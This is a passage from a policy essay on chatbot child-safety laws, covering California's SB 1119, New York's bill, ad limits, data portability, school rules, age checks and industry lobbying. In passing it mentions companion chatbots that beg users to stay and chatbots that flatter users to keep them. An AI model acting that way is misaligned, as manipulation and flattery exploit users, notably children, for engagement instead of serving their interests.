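A general duty of care would require a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If a court considered the crisis response in the first section's example a reasonable precaution, a company that left it out might have to pay for all the harm the response would have prevented. A company that had added it would owe nothing for the harm that still occurred. Unlike New York's list, this duty would cover faults that lawmakers hadn't thought of. But companies may learn only in court what counted as reasonable, and cautious ones may withdraw useful features.

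Americans for Responsible Innovation wants this duty to include safety tests and published results. It argues that OpenAI could then have caught the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. That is plausible for a missing crisis referral, which a test can reveal in an afternoon. But a company would have to follow users for months after release to detect dependence.

Limits on advertising would restrict one source of revenue. SB 1119 bars companies from using personal information in a child's chats to target ads, but lets them show ads that match the child's expressed interest in a product. A teenager who asks about running shoes could see an ad for them. This exception is harder to defend when a teenager who dislikes her body asks about diet products. The Youth AI Privacy Act would avoid such cases by banning the ads altogether. For adults, OpenAI has voluntarily decided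 to keep ads away from conversations about mental health, and a law could stop it from abandoning that policy under pressure from a rival. An ad ban would do little about companion chatbots that beg users to stay, however, because subscriptions and return visits would be as valuable as before.

Letting users move their data to another chatbot would reduce the advantage of releasing first. European data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided, though a new chatbot may not be able to use that data well. In the model of the race described earlier, lowering the share of customers that an early firm keeps from 90% to 70% makes both firms wait. But if users prefer flattery, easier switching would make a frank chatbot lose them sooner. Moving intimate conversations between companies also creates more chances for a leak.

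Schools can limit AI use for all pupils at once, which matters because many parents who would support a ban still buy AI for their own child. If a teacher moves graded essays into the classroom, no pupil falls behind classmates by writing without AI. Pupils still compete with those at other schools for university places, so common coursework rules across an exam system would remove more of the pressure to use AI.

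The closest measured evidence on restricting AI in schools comes from phone bans. Beland and Murphy (2016) found that bans in English schools raised test scores by about 6% of a standard deviation, and by 14% among the weakest pupils. A later Swedish study by Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors found no effect. Unlike phones, AI can also teach, so a school would do better to restrict it where it replaces the pupil's work than to ban it everywhere.

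### What the rules could cost

A company can avoid most of SB 1119 by keeping children out. Some probably will, and children would then lose the benefits of these products as well as avoid the harms. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business lobby, argued that the New York bill would in effect ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The law exempts research and technical assistance, but only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics, which excludes products like ChatGPT. A company could still offer minors a version without the banned features, so "ban" seems too strong.

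In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media, and favors parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls help least when parents aren't involved, and the Common Sense Media survey suggests this is common.

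Age checks also burden adults. Suppose a service has 900 adults and 100 children, and its system mistakes 12% of the children for adults and 5% of the adults for children. It would miss 12 children and ask 45 adults to prove their age or accept a children's version. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data immediately afterwards. These rules reduce the privacy risk only if companies comply. Both states also let a company skip the checks if it gives everyone the protected version.

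Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $500,000 audit takes 1% of revenue at a company earning $50 million, but 0.001% at one earning $50 billion. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly's legislative analysis, *SB 1119*. The audit exemption partly answers this objection, but it leaves small apps unexamined for longer.

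Users may also move to products with fewer safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports regulation, sees a sign of this in the popularity of romantic role-play apps among teenagers. If a safeguard halves the harm to users who stay but drives one in ten to another product, total harm still falls unless that product is more than 5.5 times as harmful as the original. A model that people download and run themselves could be that harmful, because no company is there to refer them to a crisis line.

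### Why industry has the stronger voice

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Suppose a rule would cost four companies $100 million each and give 200 million users benefits worth $5 each. Together, the users would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $400 million. If a $4 million lobbying campaign could stop the rule, any one of the companies would pay for it alone. A user who spent an hour writing to a legislator would probably lose more than $5 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing the outcome.

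In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each registered nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California, and two other industry groups spent $60,000 and $40,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. These sums, which cover many bills besides the ones on chatbots, are tiny for the industry but large compared with a state legislator's resources. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, says that "often one or two people" in a state house lead on AI bills against some of the world's biggest companies. She belongs to a group chat in which legislators compare what lobbyists tell them, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026).

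Leading the Future, a political campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both groups deal with AI policy in general. The money for safeguards also fits Olson's argument, since much of it came from another large company rather than from users.

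Industry has not been able to stop these laws altogether. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but the state senate approved the final version by 39 votes to none. OpenAI supported the bill. Federal legislation has made less progress despite broad support. The Senate passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, according to K-12 Dive, but Congress still hasn't enacted it.

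Technology companies' influence is easier to see in the details of bills, which few voters follow. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that these companies are trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in several states. Arizona's would apply some of its protections only to "an account holder who is a minor", which could leave out children who use a chatbot without an account. Some attorneys general would also have to request funding before they could enforce such a law.

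Olson's argument also helps explain which harms get attention. Bereaved parents are few and have an overwhelming reason to act, so they can organise where ordinary users can't. California named its law after one family's son. Pupils whose writing slowly gets worse have no comparable group acting for them. SB 1119 and Article 48 set detailed rules for romance, flattery and self-harm, but neither has a rule against a chatbot writing a child's essay.
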